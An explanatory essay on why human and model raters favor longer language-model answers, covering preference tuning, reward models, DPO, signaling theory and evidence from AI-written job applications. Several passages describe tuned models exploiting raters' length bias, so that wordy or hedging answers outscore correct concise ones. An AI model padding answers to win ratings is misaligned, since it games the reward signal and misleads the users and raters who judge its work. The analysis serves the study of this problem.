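# Response length as a cheap signal of effort to human and model raters

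## How ratings train language models, and the argument about length

People who compare two answers from a language model often prefer the longer one, and language models used as raters often do too. Developers train new models on such comparisons, so raters' preference for length can lead to longer answers for every user. In the post that introduced ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) described the model as "often excessively verbose" and partly blamed its raters, because "trainers prefer longer answers that look more comprehensive".

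One explanation comes from signaling theory, which economists and biologists use to study how one party judges a trait in another that it cannot see directly. A signal is something a sender chooses to show and a receiver uses to make that judgment. Length could once be a reasonable signal of effort or competence, because three careful pages took a person an evening and usually some knowledge of the subject. A language model can write three pages in seconds, whether or not its answer is right. Length from a model is therefore a cheap signal, meaning one that takes little or no effort to send, whatever the sender's quality. Raters who still reward length are following a rule that worked when people did the writing.

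That story contains several separate claims, any of which could be false. Tracing how a single rating trains a model helps show where each claim would have to show up.

### From one choice to a changed model

Preference tuning is the stage of training in which developers adjust a language model using judgments of which of two answers is better. By then the model has learned from a very large body of text and, usually, from example answers that people wrote. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

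In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) asked several models to name the largest planet in our solar system. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, answered only "Jupiter". DeepSeek-v3.2, a much newer Chinese model, also named Jupiter, then added bullet points on its size, mass, composition and famous red storm, and named Jupiter again at the end. Suppose a rater sees these two correct answers side by side and picks the longer one.

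The training data mostly records which answer a rater chose, not whether the rater liked its extra facts, its tidy layout or its length. The chosen answer may not even be good, because, as Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, it only has to beat the alternatives shown. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI gathered such choices for InstructGPT, a close relative of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same request, and a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

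Next, the developers train a reward model, a second model that takes a question and an answer and outputs a single number. They fit it so that the difference between two answers' numbers matches the log odds that a rater prefers the first to the second. If raters choose the long answer in 60% of pairs like the Jupiter one, the odds are 1.5 to 1 and the difference is about 0.41.

Reward models can easily learn to use length as a feature. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected more than 40,000 comparisons from raters instructed in writing to favor the shorter answer in a tie. A reward model fitted to the English-language part of these data scored a correct answer above an incorrect one 84.6% of the time when both were concise, but only 59.8% of the time when the incorrect answer was long. For a reward model fitted to the multilingual part, the figure fell only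 from 84.7% to 78.3%, so the weakness seems to depend heavily on the data.

In the last step the language model answers a fresh batch of questions, the reward model scores each answer, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from where it started, because the reward model is accurate only on text like the text it learned from. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the formula for the point at which reward and penalty balance:

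new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(reward ÷ β)

Here β is the weight on the penalty. Suppose the model initially gives the short and long Jupiter answers equally often. With β at 0.1, a gap of 0.41 multiplies the odds of the long answer by nearly 60, so the tuned model gives it about 98% of the time, even though raters preferred it only 60% of the time. The model would match the raters' split only if β were 1.

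These numbers are illustrative, since a training run may not reach the balance point. But 0.1 is not an extreme setting, as Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) used 0.04 in their standard runs in *A Long Way to Go*. The arithmetic also fits an observation in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) that tuned models lengthen their answers by far more than the length gap between preferred and rejected answers in the data.

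Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model by rearranging the formula so that an answer's reward is calculated from how far its probability has moved since the start of tuning. Developers can therefore train directly on the rated pairs, raising the probability of each preferred answer and lowering that of each rejected one, with bigger adjustments where the model's implied rewards put the pair badly out of order. The method is still in use. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a new model, describes a version that averages the implied reward over the length of the answer.

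Developers rarely run the pipeline just once. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as an ongoing process with fresh preference data and updated reward models, so raters in a later round may be comparing answers that an earlier round already made longer. Many of the raters are now LLM judges, which are language models that developers prompt to score or compare answers. According to Lambert, nobody outside the leading companies knows the balance between human and model ratings in the latest systems.

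According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), developers often skip preference tuning when a computer can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding. The argument about length therefore applies mainly to explanations, advice and other prose that someone has to judge.

### Length, elaboration, padding and verbosity

"Long" and "verbose" mean different things, though writers on this subject tend to use them interchangeably. Four possible answers to the Jupiter question show the difference.

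| Answer | Words | What the extra words are |
|---|---|---|
| "Jupiter." | 1 | None |
| "Jupiter. It has more than twice the mass of the other planets put together and is about eleven times as wide as Earth." | 23 | Elaboration |
| "Great question! When it comes to the largest planet in our solar system, the answer is Jupiter. So the largest planet is Jupiter." | 23 | Padding |
| "Great question! Jupiter is the largest planet in our solar system. It has more than twice the mass of the other planets put together and is about eleven times as wide as Earth. So, to sum up, the largest planet is Jupiter." | 42 | Both |

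Length is the number of words in an answer. The answer with two facts about Jupiter and the answer that greets the user and repeats itself are both 23 words long, so a reader can't tell them apart by length. Elaboration is added content, such as reasons, examples and caveats, which may or may not help the reader. Padding is extra text that adds no new information.

Verbosity is length beyond what the question called for. Under the guidelines Wang and colleagues gave their raters, an answer can be verbose through repetition or through rich detail, and two answers of the same length can differ in verbosity if the questions differ. Borisov and colleagues measure verbosity by writing a minimal sufficient answer to each question, the shortest one that is still correct and clear, and counting the characters a model produces beyond it. For the planet question the minimum is "Jupiter", so every other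 answer in the table is verbose.

If a teacher asks how to describe Jupiter's size to a class of nine-year-olds, the two facts are now about the right amount of detail, the one-word answer is useless, and the padding still adds nothing.

A longer answer is sometimes better. If someone asks for a command that deletes every file older than thirty days from a work server, one line is enough, but a better answer also explains how to list the matching files first and warns that the deletion can't be undone. That answer may be five times as long, and a rater who picks it has judged well. Singhal and colleagues mostly warn about length, but they allow that it may be legitimate to optimize for, since longer answers can be more informative.

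Length bias means preferring a longer answer when its content does not justify the preference, so preferring longer answers is not a fault in itself. *One Bias After Another* (2026) applies a similar standard to reward models. The models need not be neutral about length in general, but length alone should not change the reward when correctness is held fixed, so that wordiness cannot lift an incorrect answer above a correct one.

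### The argument in five premises

With these terms in place, the argument runs as follows. Each premise comes with the kind of evidence that would count against it.

1. Among human writers, length went with effort or competence. This would fail if essays, letters and forum answers from before language models showed no link between length and the time people spent, or between length and the quality that independent experts found. Votes can't settle it. On Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, Singhal and colleagues found that the longer of two answers was the one with more upvotes in 59.6% of pairs, but voters who simply liked length would produce the same figure.

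2. Raters use length as evidence of effort or competence. They might favor long answers for quite different reasons: more facts, a better chance of covering what they wanted, mistakes that are harder to spot. The premise would be in trouble if the preference vanished between answers with equal content, or if it stayed just as strong among raters who knew the extra words took no effort. Raters' own comments are ambiguous. Wang and colleagues found words about length or detail in 31.2% of the reasons their raters gave, but the list of words they searched for includes "concise" as well as "thorough".

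3. Length costs a model almost nothing, whatever the quality of its answer. Words do cost electricity and money, roughly in proportion to their number, as Borisov and colleagues note. The bill is the same for a good paragraph and a bad one, though, and signaling theory turns on whether a signal costs worse senders more. Contrary evidence would be a cost that falls harder on worse answers, for instance if weak models that wrote more also made more visible mistakes and lost ratings for it.

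4. Training on ratings therefore lengthens answers. Suppose raters preferred long answers, nobody applied a correction, and the tuned model's answers stayed the same length anyway: that would be a direct counterexample. Equal growth after training on ratings with no preference for length would also hurt, because the cause would then lie elsewhere. Growth itself is easy to find. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), one small open model's answers doubled in length. But *One Bias After Another* reports that some leading reward models now mark down wordy answers, and training on those should push length the other way.

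5. As answers lengthen, raters can learn less from length. Lengthening is not enough for this by itself. If every answer grew by 200 words, the ranking by length would be unchanged and so would the correlation between length and quality. Good and bad answers must become more alike in length, or length must come to vary for reasons that have nothing to do with quality. The quantity to watch is informativeness, how much a signal reduces the receiver's uncertainty about quality, measured here by the squared correlation between the two. If it held steady or rose over successive rounds of training, the premise would be false.

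Some of the premises can be true while others are false. Training should lengthen answers whatever reason raters have for preferring long ones, so the growth in length does not prove that raters were looking for effort. If they simply wanted more facts, training would still lengthen answers, and signaling theory would explain very little.

### Who or what sends the signal

By definition, a signal needs a sender who chooses it, such as a job applicant who writes a longer letter to look keen. A language model fits this definition only in part, because training can lengthen its answers without the model intending to impress anyone. The model produces both short and long answers, raters favor the long ones, and the algorithm raises the probability of whatever scored well, so long answers become more common.

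When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT gave a long answer. It stated that nobody could accurately predict the result, listed the factors involved, and only then mentioned that the pumpkin might break. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that their own instructions were the cause. They had asked raters to reward humility about what one knows, so the raters may have rewarded hedging, and the reward model may have learned that preference. InstructGPT could have learned to hedge this way without any wish to seem humble. The case also gives some reason to doubt the second premise, because the answer's length probably came from the raters' preference for caution and had little to do with apparent effort.

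The developer could also be considered the sender. Developers have intentions, and they gain from high ratings, write the raters' instructions, and set the penalty β. But they seldom choose the length of any particular answer, and OpenAI listed wordiness among ChatGPT's limitations.

This vagueness doesn't affect most of the argument, which requires only a process that moves answers toward what raters reward. Training is such a process. The analogy is weaker in another respect. In the usual signaling story, senders have some idea of their own quality, and better senders signal more, whereas a model may write more when its answer is worse. Borisov and colleagues describe earlier research in which models' wordier answers were often less accurate, and in which wordiness was associated with signs of uncertainty. Where that holds, a long answer from a model is a reason to doubt it slightly more.

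## When a signal tells the receiver something

Whether a signal is informative depends largely on which senders find it hard to produce. A signal can come to require a tenth of the effort and still separate good senders from bad ones, and a signal that requires great effort can carry no information. Signaling theory therefore doesn't support the argument that length was informative when long responses were hard to write and stopped being informative once they became easy.

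### Spence's model with words in place of schooling

The model in Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) also applies to response length. Spence asked how employers could learn about applicants' ability when every applicant has reason to look able. In his main example, education, he assumed for simplicity that schooling did not make workers more productive and that it was less of a burden for abler workers, counting time and strain as well as fees.

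Suppose a reader who can't judge the subject has to tell able writers from less able ones. Being thought able is worth 6 units of effort to any writer, and being thought less able is worth nothing. A bare answer takes no effort and counts as zero words. Every 100 words beyond that take an able writer 1 unit of effort and a less able writer 3, because the less able writer has to look more things up and start over more often. The extra words are useful to the reader only as a clue about who wrote them.

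Suppose the reader takes anyone who writes at least 400 words for competent and everyone else for incompetent. Only reaching 400 words changes the reader's judgment, so each writer chooses between exactly 400 words and a bare answer. Being judged competent is worth 6 units of effort to any writer. Writing 400 words takes an able writer 4 units, so they do it, but it would take a less able writer 12, so they give the bare answer. The reader therefore judges every writer correctly and has no reason to drop the rule.

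There is nothing special about 400. At 150 words the less able writer would pay 4.5 to gain 6, so both would write and the rule would fail. At 700 words even the able writer would give up. Any threshold from 200 to 600 words separates the two, though at each end of the range one of them is indifferent. In general, a threshold works if

prize ÷ less able writer's cost ≤ threshold ≤ prize ÷ able writer's cost

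which here gives 6 ÷ 3 = 2 and 6 ÷ 1 = 6, in hundreds of words.

In a separating equilibrium, better and worse senders choose different signals, so the receiver can tell them apart, and nobody gains by changing only their own behavior. This depends on the single-crossing condition, which is that increasing the signal is easier for a better sender than for a worse one.

Raising the threshold makes able writers put in more effort, from 2 at the bottom of the range to 6 at the top, without giving the reader any more information. If half of all writers are able and the reader ignored length, every writer would get the average reputation, worth 3. With the threshold at 400 words, able writers are left with 2 after subtracting their effort and less able writers get nothing, so both groups would be better off if the reader ignored length. Spence found the same in his example. Nothing in the model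 pushes the threshold down to the lowest level that still works.

The same costs permit an outcome in which the reader learns nothing from length. Suppose the reader assumes that any answer under 80 words comes from an incompetent writer and draws no conclusion from a longer one. Half of all writers are able, so an answer of 80 words earns the average reputation of 3. It costs the able writer 0.8 and the less able writer 2.4, and both write it. This is a pooling equilibrium, in which all senders choose the same signal. The reader may be wrong about short answers but never finds out, because nobody writes one. Spence concluded that a job could have a stable entry requirement that served no function. Some courtesies in business letters may be requirements of this kind.

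When able and less able writers all write responses of the same length, an able writer could try to stand out by writing 200 words. A less able writer would not gain from doing the same, even if it fooled the reader completely, so a reader who thought it through would conclude that the writer was able. Many economists therefore consider this kind of pooling implausible. However, the argument depends on the reader reasoning this carefully, and it works only while standing out is worth the effort for the able writer.

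### What happens when writing gets cheaper

If both writers' costs fall tenfold, to 0.1 and 0.3 per 100 words, the old threshold of 400 words no longer separates them, because the less able writer can reach it at a cost of 1.2. If readers notice that long answers have stopped predicting competence, they can raise the threshold, and any value from 2,000 to 6,000 words separates the writers as well as before. At 2,000 words the able writer's cost is 2, the same as for 200 words before the fall. The reader now has to read ten times as much to get the same information, but the model doesn't count the reader's time.

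But readers' patience is limited, so suppose nobody reads past 1,000 words. A less able writer can produce all 1,000 with 3 units of effort and gain a reputation worth as much as 6, so no threshold up to 1,000 words keeps less able writers from imitating able ones. If two thirds of writers are able, everyone can end up writing 1,000 words for a reputation worth 4, and readers can't tell from length who is able. If only a quarter are able, less able writers join in until they produce half of the long answers. A long answer is then worth 3, which equals the effort it takes them, and a short answer still shows that its writer is less able.

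Spence made a similar point with an example in which schooling came only in fixed amounts. One unit was too little to tell the groups apart and three units cost too much for anyone, so he called differing costs "necessary but not sufficient" for signaling.

Length separates the writers less reliably when their costs are equal. If the cost is 0.1 per 100 words for both, only a threshold of exactly 6,000 words could separate them, and at that length both are indifferent between writing and not writing. Any small change in the prize or the shared cost would lead both to write or neither to write, ending the separation. If the cost is zero, no threshold can separate them.

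| Able writer's cost per 100 words | Less able writer's cost per 100 words | Thresholds that separate them | Least the able writer must spend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 200 to 600 words | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 2,000 to 6,000 words | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.3, but readers stop at 1,000 words | None | No amount is enough |
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 5,000 to 6,000 words | 5 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 6,000 words exactly, with both indifferent | 6 |

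Separation therefore depends on the difference between the two costs, and the general level of cost only determines how long the answers get. If length is limited, the level also affects separation, because the longest answer anyone will read has to cost the less able writer at least as much as the prize is worth.

*Providing information can be a stable non-cooperative evolutionary strategy* (Dessalles, 2011), a paper on the origins of language, reports a similar result from a simulation. In one version, individuals spend resources to display their ability and so attract followers. When each can have at most three followers, only the top third find it worthwhile to signal, however many resources a signal takes. In another version, where individuals choose one another as friends, those in the upper range all send the same signal, because signaling less would drop them from the elite and signaling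 more would use extra resources for the same friends.

Lowering the stakes has a different effect from raising the cost of words. If the prize for seeming competent fell from 6 to 3 in the original example, the workable thresholds would run from 100 to 300 words, and the able writer would need to spend only 1. Raising the cost per word for everyone would also shorten the answers, but the able writer would still have to spend at least 2. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (2026) compares the two approaches in a more general model, where lowering the stakes reduces what people spend on signaling but also what they gain from it.

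The row with costs of 0.1 and 0.12 is perhaps the closest to writing with AI help. The able writer is still slightly better off, but has to spend 5 of the 6 to prove it. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) studies this case, with AI tools that save weaker senders more effort than stronger ones. Imitation gets easier, so a strong sender has to produce more to stand out, which can take more effort than the tool saves. Senders may also stay in a pool because standing out takes more effort than recognition is worth. Over part of the range, a weak sender with AI can produce a better document with less effort than a strong sender working by hand, which reverses single crossing. Senders in Vaccari's model can also use evidence that AI is less able to supply, such as a supervised work trial, and pooling survives only when they have used up all such evidence that the receiver will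 accept.

Cetemen and Ozdenoren (2026), in *AI and the Market for Signals*, model workers of many ability levels who can buy AI output and submit it as their own. In the outcome they focus on, employers can still infer everyone's ability. But purchases by weaker workers raise the standard that stronger ones must meet, so the strongest can work harder than they did before AI. As the price of AI output approaches zero, the volume that workers submit grows without limit. Where the output has no value in itself, as with a student's exercises, even the strongest end up no better off than the weakest, as in the bottom row of the table, where the able writer spends the entire prize. The separation is also fragile, because Cetemen and Ozdenoren assume all workers are equally good at using AI and must add a small link between ability and AI use to select this outcome over others.

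It is unclear whether single crossing held for length even among people. An expert probably writes 100 sound words faster than a beginner, but an expert's time is also worth more. Cutting a text takes work too, and Pascal once apologized for a long letter by saying that he had not had time to make it shorter. Where writing concisely is harder than writing at length, a short answer may be the better sign of ability. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025), a study of job applications, assumes that effort is easier for more able workers, but the signal it studies is how closely an application fits the job, which is harder to fake by hand than word count.

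### Free messages that still inform

In Spence's model, length can't distinguish one writer from another if writing more takes no extra effort. Yet people often learn from messages that take almost no effort to send. When a colleague says that a meeting has moved to another room, others believe it because the colleague gains nothing by sending them to the wrong place.

Economists call free, unverifiable messages cheap talk. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed that when the sender's and the receiver's interests agree only in part, the sender never reports the exact facts, only which of several ranges they fall in. If the two sides settle on the most informative arrangement available, the receiver does better the more closely their interests agree.

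An example adapted from Wolitzky (2024), *Lecture 4*, from an MIT course, shows why a rough message can be credible when an exact one can't. An assistant reads documents and tells a manager how long to spend on each. The right time is 0, 15, 30 or 45 minutes, all equally likely, but the assistant wants the manager to spend 11 minutes more than that. If the manager believed exact reports, an assistant with a worthless document would claim that it deserved 15 minutes, because the assistant wants 11 and 15 is closer to that than 0. The assistant has the same temptation to round up with other documents, so exact reports aren't credible.

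"Skip it" and "read it" remain credible, however. On hearing "read it", the manager spends 30 minutes, the average of the three cases in which the document is worth reading. An assistant with a worthless document wants the manager to spend 11 minutes on it. "Read it" would get 19 minutes too many and "skip it" 11 too few, so the assistant truthfully says "skip it". An assistant with a 15-minute document wants 26 minutes, which is closer to 30 than to zero, so it says "read it". The manager therefore learns whether the document is worth reading, but not how much time it deserves, from a message that takes no effort to send.

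Length could inform the reader when writer and reader want roughly the same thing. Someone who asks an expert a question and gets a two-page answer may reasonably infer that the matter is complicated. The inference fails if the writer only wants to impress. Wolitzky notes that a receiver learns nothing from cheap talk when the sender always wants the same one of two responses, such as acceptance over rejection. A language model tuned to win comparisons is close to that case, since a win counts the same whether the answer is right or wrong.

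Even then, a seller who doesn't care which of two goods the buyer takes can credibly say which is better. In Wolitzky's example, this raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. By analogy, the division of words within an answer might show which points matter most, even if the answer's total length doesn't indicate its quality. Wolitzky doubts that this is robust, because a slight preference for selling one of the goods could determine what the seller says.

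*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one end of a range and information that a sender can withhold but can't fake at the other. Many signals fall in between, including some that take almost no effort to send but are still honest because receivers can check them.

### The peacock and the sparrow

Biologists long explained honest signals with the handicap principle, which Amotz Zahavi proposed in 1975. It holds that an honest signal has to burden the animal that sends it. A peacock's tail, for example, is believable because only a healthy bird can bear the strain of growing it and carrying it around.

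Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001), in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, showed that animals can signal honestly without incurring a penalty. In their simplest model, an animal can safely signal any quality up to its true one, but dies if it signals a higher one. Every animal then signals its true quality and none is penalized. If the penalty instead rises smoothly, but steeply enough around the true quality, the penalty for an honest signal can still be as close to zero as one likes. Animals stay honest because of the penalty they would incur for exaggerating, which an observer will miss by measuring only the penalties that honest animals incur.

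Lachmann and colleagues use sparrows as an example, though they admit it is disputed. A male's black bib advertises how well he fights. Black feathers take few resources to grow, but other sparrows attack a bird whose bib is too big for him. A peahen can't check a peacock's signal this way, because the quality of his genes will show only in their offspring. Lachmann and colleagues therefore expect cheap signals where interests coincide or where the receiver can verify the claim, and costly signals elsewhere. The same reasoning applies to much of human speech. A buyer who learns that a car gets 20 miles per gallon will be angry with a dealer who promised 30, but not with one who promised 10.

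To see how this would work for length, suppose that writing takes neither of the two writers any effort. The able writer knows enough to fill 600 words and the less able writer enough to fill 200, and beyond that each has to make things up. Suppose also that the reader catches enough of the inventions that every 100 invented words lowers the writer's reputation by 3. If the threshold is 500 words, the able writer can pass without inventing anything. The less able writer would have to invent 300 words, losing 9 to gain 6, and so gives a short answer. Length then separates the two perfectly, even though writing is effortless for both.

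Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023) extended the result to a broad class of models in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*. In these models, an honest signal can have no cost, or even benefit the signaler apart from any response it gets, whether costs and benefits add or multiply. They point to findings that peacocks with longer trains take off faster than those with shorter ones, although a handicap would be expected to slow them down. They also warn that showing that an honest outcome is possible doesn't show that animals will reach it.

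*How Wasteful is Signaling?* describes separation as necessarily wasteful, and it differs from Lachmann and colleagues mostly in its assumptions. In the models that economists usually study, every increase in the signal costs every sender something. Lachmann and colleagues allow the cost to stay near zero until a sender exaggerates. This is plausible when the receiver imposes the cost, but much less so when the cost comes from producing the signal, such as growing a tail or writing a page.

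If raters catch a language model's errors and mark its answers down for them, length could remain informative even when writing more takes little effort. Lachmann and colleagues show that honest senders also face penalties if receivers sometimes punish honest signals by accident. A rater who mistakes an unfamiliar fact for an error would penalize a good long answer in this way.

Senders keep looking for ways to produce a signal with less effort, as people did when they began writing with AI, but they can't so easily reduce a penalty that receivers impose. Penalties depend on checking, however, which is hard, and raters are most likely to rely on length when they can't check an answer. In those cases, the model can also invent things without being penalized.

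### A model with AI in it

Spence's writers either clear the threshold or they don't. Real answers vary by degrees, and readers are rarely certain what to make of them. Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, offer a model that suits this better. A sender, such as a job applicant writing a cover letter, produces

signal = effort + expertise + AI boost + noise

The boost is how much AI improves the sender's letter, and it is zero without AI. The receiver wants to know only the sender's expertise. The receiver knows that AI is available but not how much it helped any one sender.

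Effort carries no information in this model. One more unit of effort raises every sender's signal by the same amount and is equally burdensome for everyone, so all senders choose the same effort and the receiver subtracts it. Senders work harder when receivers trust the signal more. Experts stand out because they produce a stronger signal with the same effort, so a strong application letter doesn't show that its writer worked harder than the other applicants.

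How much the signal reveals depends on how widely the other parts vary and whether they vary together. Informativeness, the squared correlation between signal and expertise, is

(E + C)² ÷ [E × (E + B + N + 2C)]

where E, B and N are the variances of expertise, boost and noise, and C is the covariance of boost and expertise. The covariance is positive if AI helps experts more and negative if it helps them less. A receiver who makes the best use of the signal still has an average squared error of E × (1 − informativeness).

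If expertise and noise each have a variance of 1, informativeness without AI is 1 ÷ 2, or 0.5. The example then adds a boost with a variance of 2, the value Cowgill and colleagues use to illustrate their result.

| Boost from AI | Variance of the signal | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0.5 |
| The same for everyone | 2 | 0.5 |
| Varies, unrelated to expertise | 4 | 0.25 |
| Varies, covariance with expertise of 1 | 6 | 0.67 |
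| Varies, covariance with expertise of −1 | 2 | 0 |

If AI boosts everyone equally, readers can allow for it and lose no information. A boost that varies for reasons unrelated to expertise adds noise and halves the signal's informativeness. But if the boost goes mainly to experts, it pulls them further ahead of everyone else, and readers learn more than they did before AI. The break-even covariance between boost and expertise is about 0.62, the positive solution of C² + C = 1. With these variances, that is a correlation of about 0.44, so a slight advantage for experts isn't enough to offset the added noise.

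When the covariance is −1, signals vary exactly as much as they did without AI but carry no information about expertise. A researcher who checked only whether letters had become more alike would see no change.

Cowgill and colleagues also find that AI can make the signal more informative when the covariance is extremely negative. Suppose the boost is minus twice the sender's expertise. The signal is then minus expertise plus noise, which is as informative as expertise plus noise if the reader knows to prefer the weaker-looking letter. When expertise and noise each have a variance of 1, the variance of the boost must be at least 4 for a negative covariance to make the signal as informative as it was without AI, and the table doesn't allow a variance that large.

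Cowgill and colleagues consider cases with strongly positive covariance more realistic and cite an informal test by Cleo Abram, who makes popular science videos. Abram and a trained artist each made pictures with and without the image generator DALL·E, and 3,000 people rated the results blind. DALL·E improved both sets of pictures, but it improved the artist's more. But in their own experiments with pitches by job candidates and entrepreneurs, Cowgill and colleagues estimate an average covariance slightly below zero.

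Their receivers know that AI has arrived and adjust how much weight they give the signal. A receiver who didn't adjust would do much worse. Without AI, the best estimate of expertise moves by half a point for every point of signal. If the boost from AI is unrelated to expertise, the best weight falls to a quarter and the average squared error is 0.75. Keeping the old weight of one half raises the error to 1, even if the receiver corrects for the average boost, which is the same error as ignoring the signal altogether.

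### What the boost would be for a language model's length

The signaling model applies to ratings if expertise stands for an answer's quality and the signal stands for its length. The boost is then the length that comes from a language model's writing habits, such as giving background, repeating points or ending with a summary.

Effort has no good counterpart in model tuning. The nearest is the penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point, which can limit length. That penalty depends on how improbable the long answer was before tuning, not on whether it is right, so there is no reason to expect it to be larger for bad answers, which single crossing would require.

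The boost also depends on which answers the rater compares. When the models come from different companies, much of the boost is probably house style. The difference in length between the two models' answers about Jupiter was little evidence of which model knew more astronomy, so it belongs in the row where the boost is unrelated to expertise. When a rater compares several answers from one model to the same question, the house style cancels out. The remaining differences in length depend on whether that model writes more when it has more to say or when it is unsure.

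The covariance could plausibly be positive or negative. Useful warnings from a model that knows the subject make it positive, while hedging by a model that doesn't know the answer makes it negative. The earlier research that Borisov and colleagues describe leans toward a negative covariance. The sign could easily differ between kinds of question, in which case a single figure for all of a model's answers would hide most of what a rater needs to know.

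To estimate the covariance, a researcher would need the lengths of many answers before and after tuning, and a measure of quality that doesn't come from raters who may like length. Correctness on questions with checkable answers is one such measure. But developers often skip preference tuning for those questions, and an estimate from arithmetic may not hold for advice about a lease or a rash.

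## What happened to job applications when writing became cheap

Job applications are a rare case in which researchers can compare a written signal before and after it became easy to produce. Until late 2022 most applicants had to write their own applications, and within months ChatGPT could do it for them. Researchers can also check whether applicants finished the job or had worked in the field, so they don't have to rely on a reader's taste. Such checks are seldom available when raters choose between two language-model answers.

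### Ninety seconds of effort

Galdin and Silbert studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where employers post small projects and freelancers apply with a price and a short written proposal. Their data cover about 61,000 jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024, which they split at the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Because the site recorded clicks, they could measure how long most workers took between opening a job post and submitting a proposal.

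A language model scored proposals from 0 to 18. Most of the score depended on tailoring, including signs that the worker had read the job post and understood the task. The rest depended on qualities that a worker could reuse in any application, such as clear English and a professional tone. A proposal that nearly duplicated another by the same worker got no credit for tailoring.

Before ChatGPT, a tailoring score one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chance of being hired as much as bidding about $26 less, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. The same worker wrote more tailored proposals when spending more time on them, and hired workers who had spent more time on their proposals were more likely to finish the job with a five-star review. When Galdin and Silbert accounted for time spent, the link between the score and this outcome shrank by about 41%. Employers seem to have correctly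 read tailoring largely as a sign of care.

This care took a minute and a half on average. But the average job drew 29 applications, so a worker had to make that effort many times to get one job. These results are closer to Spence's account than to the model in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, where effort carries no information.

In April 2023 Freelancer.com added a tool that writes a proposal with one click, and employers can't see who has used it. Most of the later figures below come from March 2024 onward, when employers had had time to get used to the tool.

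| | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Price cut worth as much as one standard deviation more tailoring | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Extra chance of a five-star result per point of tailoring | 1.6 percentage points | 0.3 percentage points, indistinguishable from zero |
| Average tailoring score | 5.2 | 7.5 (11.9 with the site's AI tool) |
| Standard deviation of the score | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| Average length | 89 words | 111 words (155 with the site's AI tool) |

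The later figure for five-star results is based on only 1,659 hires, but even the top of its margin of error is less than half the earlier estimate. The true drop may be larger, because when employers hired partly on tailoring, the people they hired despite generic proposals probably had other strengths. That would have made tailoring look less useful than it was.

After ChatGPT came out, the time applicants spent on an application still predicted good work, but how well they tailored it no longer indicated how much time they had spent. Among proposals written with the AI tool, those that took longer were less tailored.

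The proposals' tailoring scores became more spread out, so employers could still tell proposals apart, but the differences no longer helped them predict who would do the job well. This resembles the case in which the boost from AI varies for reasons unrelated to expertise.

### A simulated market without signals

To estimate what would happen if proposals carried no information, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market and fitted it to data from before ChatGPT. As in Spence's model, effort is easier for more able workers, so their proposals are more tailored on average. Employers weigh each proposal against its price. Galdin and Silbert estimated each worker's ability and cost of doing the job by finding the values that would make the worker's price and time spent sensible choices. The scores correlated with this estimate of ability at 0.55, which is an informativeness of about 0.3.

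In the next simulation, employers saw no proposals, only prices and a few facts about each worker, such as country and reputation on the site. Those facts accounted for about 3% of the variation in ability. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. More able workers also tended to need higher pay, so competition on price worked against them. The average winning bid fell by 5%, while the share of jobs filled barely changed.

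The 19% and 14% are simulated changes, not ones observed on Freelancer.com. The simulation covers an extreme case, since real employers still gave tailoring some weight after ChatGPT. It also relies on the single-crossing condition and uses effort as part of its estimate of ability. The link between effort and five-star reviews makes the single-crossing assumption reasonable, but both figures depend on it.

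On the real site, the completion rate after ChatGPT's release was 99% of its earlier level, which gives no sign of a steep decline in the quality of hires. But AI may have hidden such a decline by helping weaker coders finish their work.

### How employers adjusted

Cui, Dias and Ye (2026), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, looked more closely at the months around the launch of the site's AI tool, using 5.8 million applications for programming and internet marketing jobs from January to September 2023. The site launched the tool without advance notice and offered it only to workers on the more expensive membership plans, so Cui and colleagues could compare how applications changed for workers with and without access.

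Cui and colleagues measured tailoring by the overlap in vocabulary between an application and the job post, giving more weight to rarer words. Access to the tool raised tailoring by 0.16 standard deviations on average. Many workers with access didn't use it, and the researchers estimate that actual use raised tailoring by 1.31 standard deviations. Workers who had previously written the most generic applications gained the most.

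Before the launch, roughly 7% of applications got a callback, meaning a private message from the employer to the applicant. An application one standard deviation more tailored was about half a percentage point more likely to get one. After the launch, that advantage fell by 52%, to about a quarter of a point, and the link between tailoring and job offers disappeared.

These figures describe what employers did with the applications and don't measure what the applications revealed about workers. They compare results before and after the launch, because the whole market changed at once and left no unaffected employers for comparison. Another possible cause is GPT-4, a more capable model than the original ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released only a month before. The timing still suggests that the tool caused the drop, which appeared in the first month after the launch and lasted through the rest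 of the period.

Cui and colleagues divided applications into ten levels of tailoring and found that the advantage of every higher level over the lowest had shrunk. The change therefore can't be explained simply by more applications reaching a minimum level of tailoring that employers had always wanted.

Workers who wrote without the tool also lost out. The link with callbacks fell by 70% for applications written with the tool and by 36% for those written without it. Some of the latter may have been written with ChatGPT, but employers who can't tell who used AI also have reason to give every application less weight.

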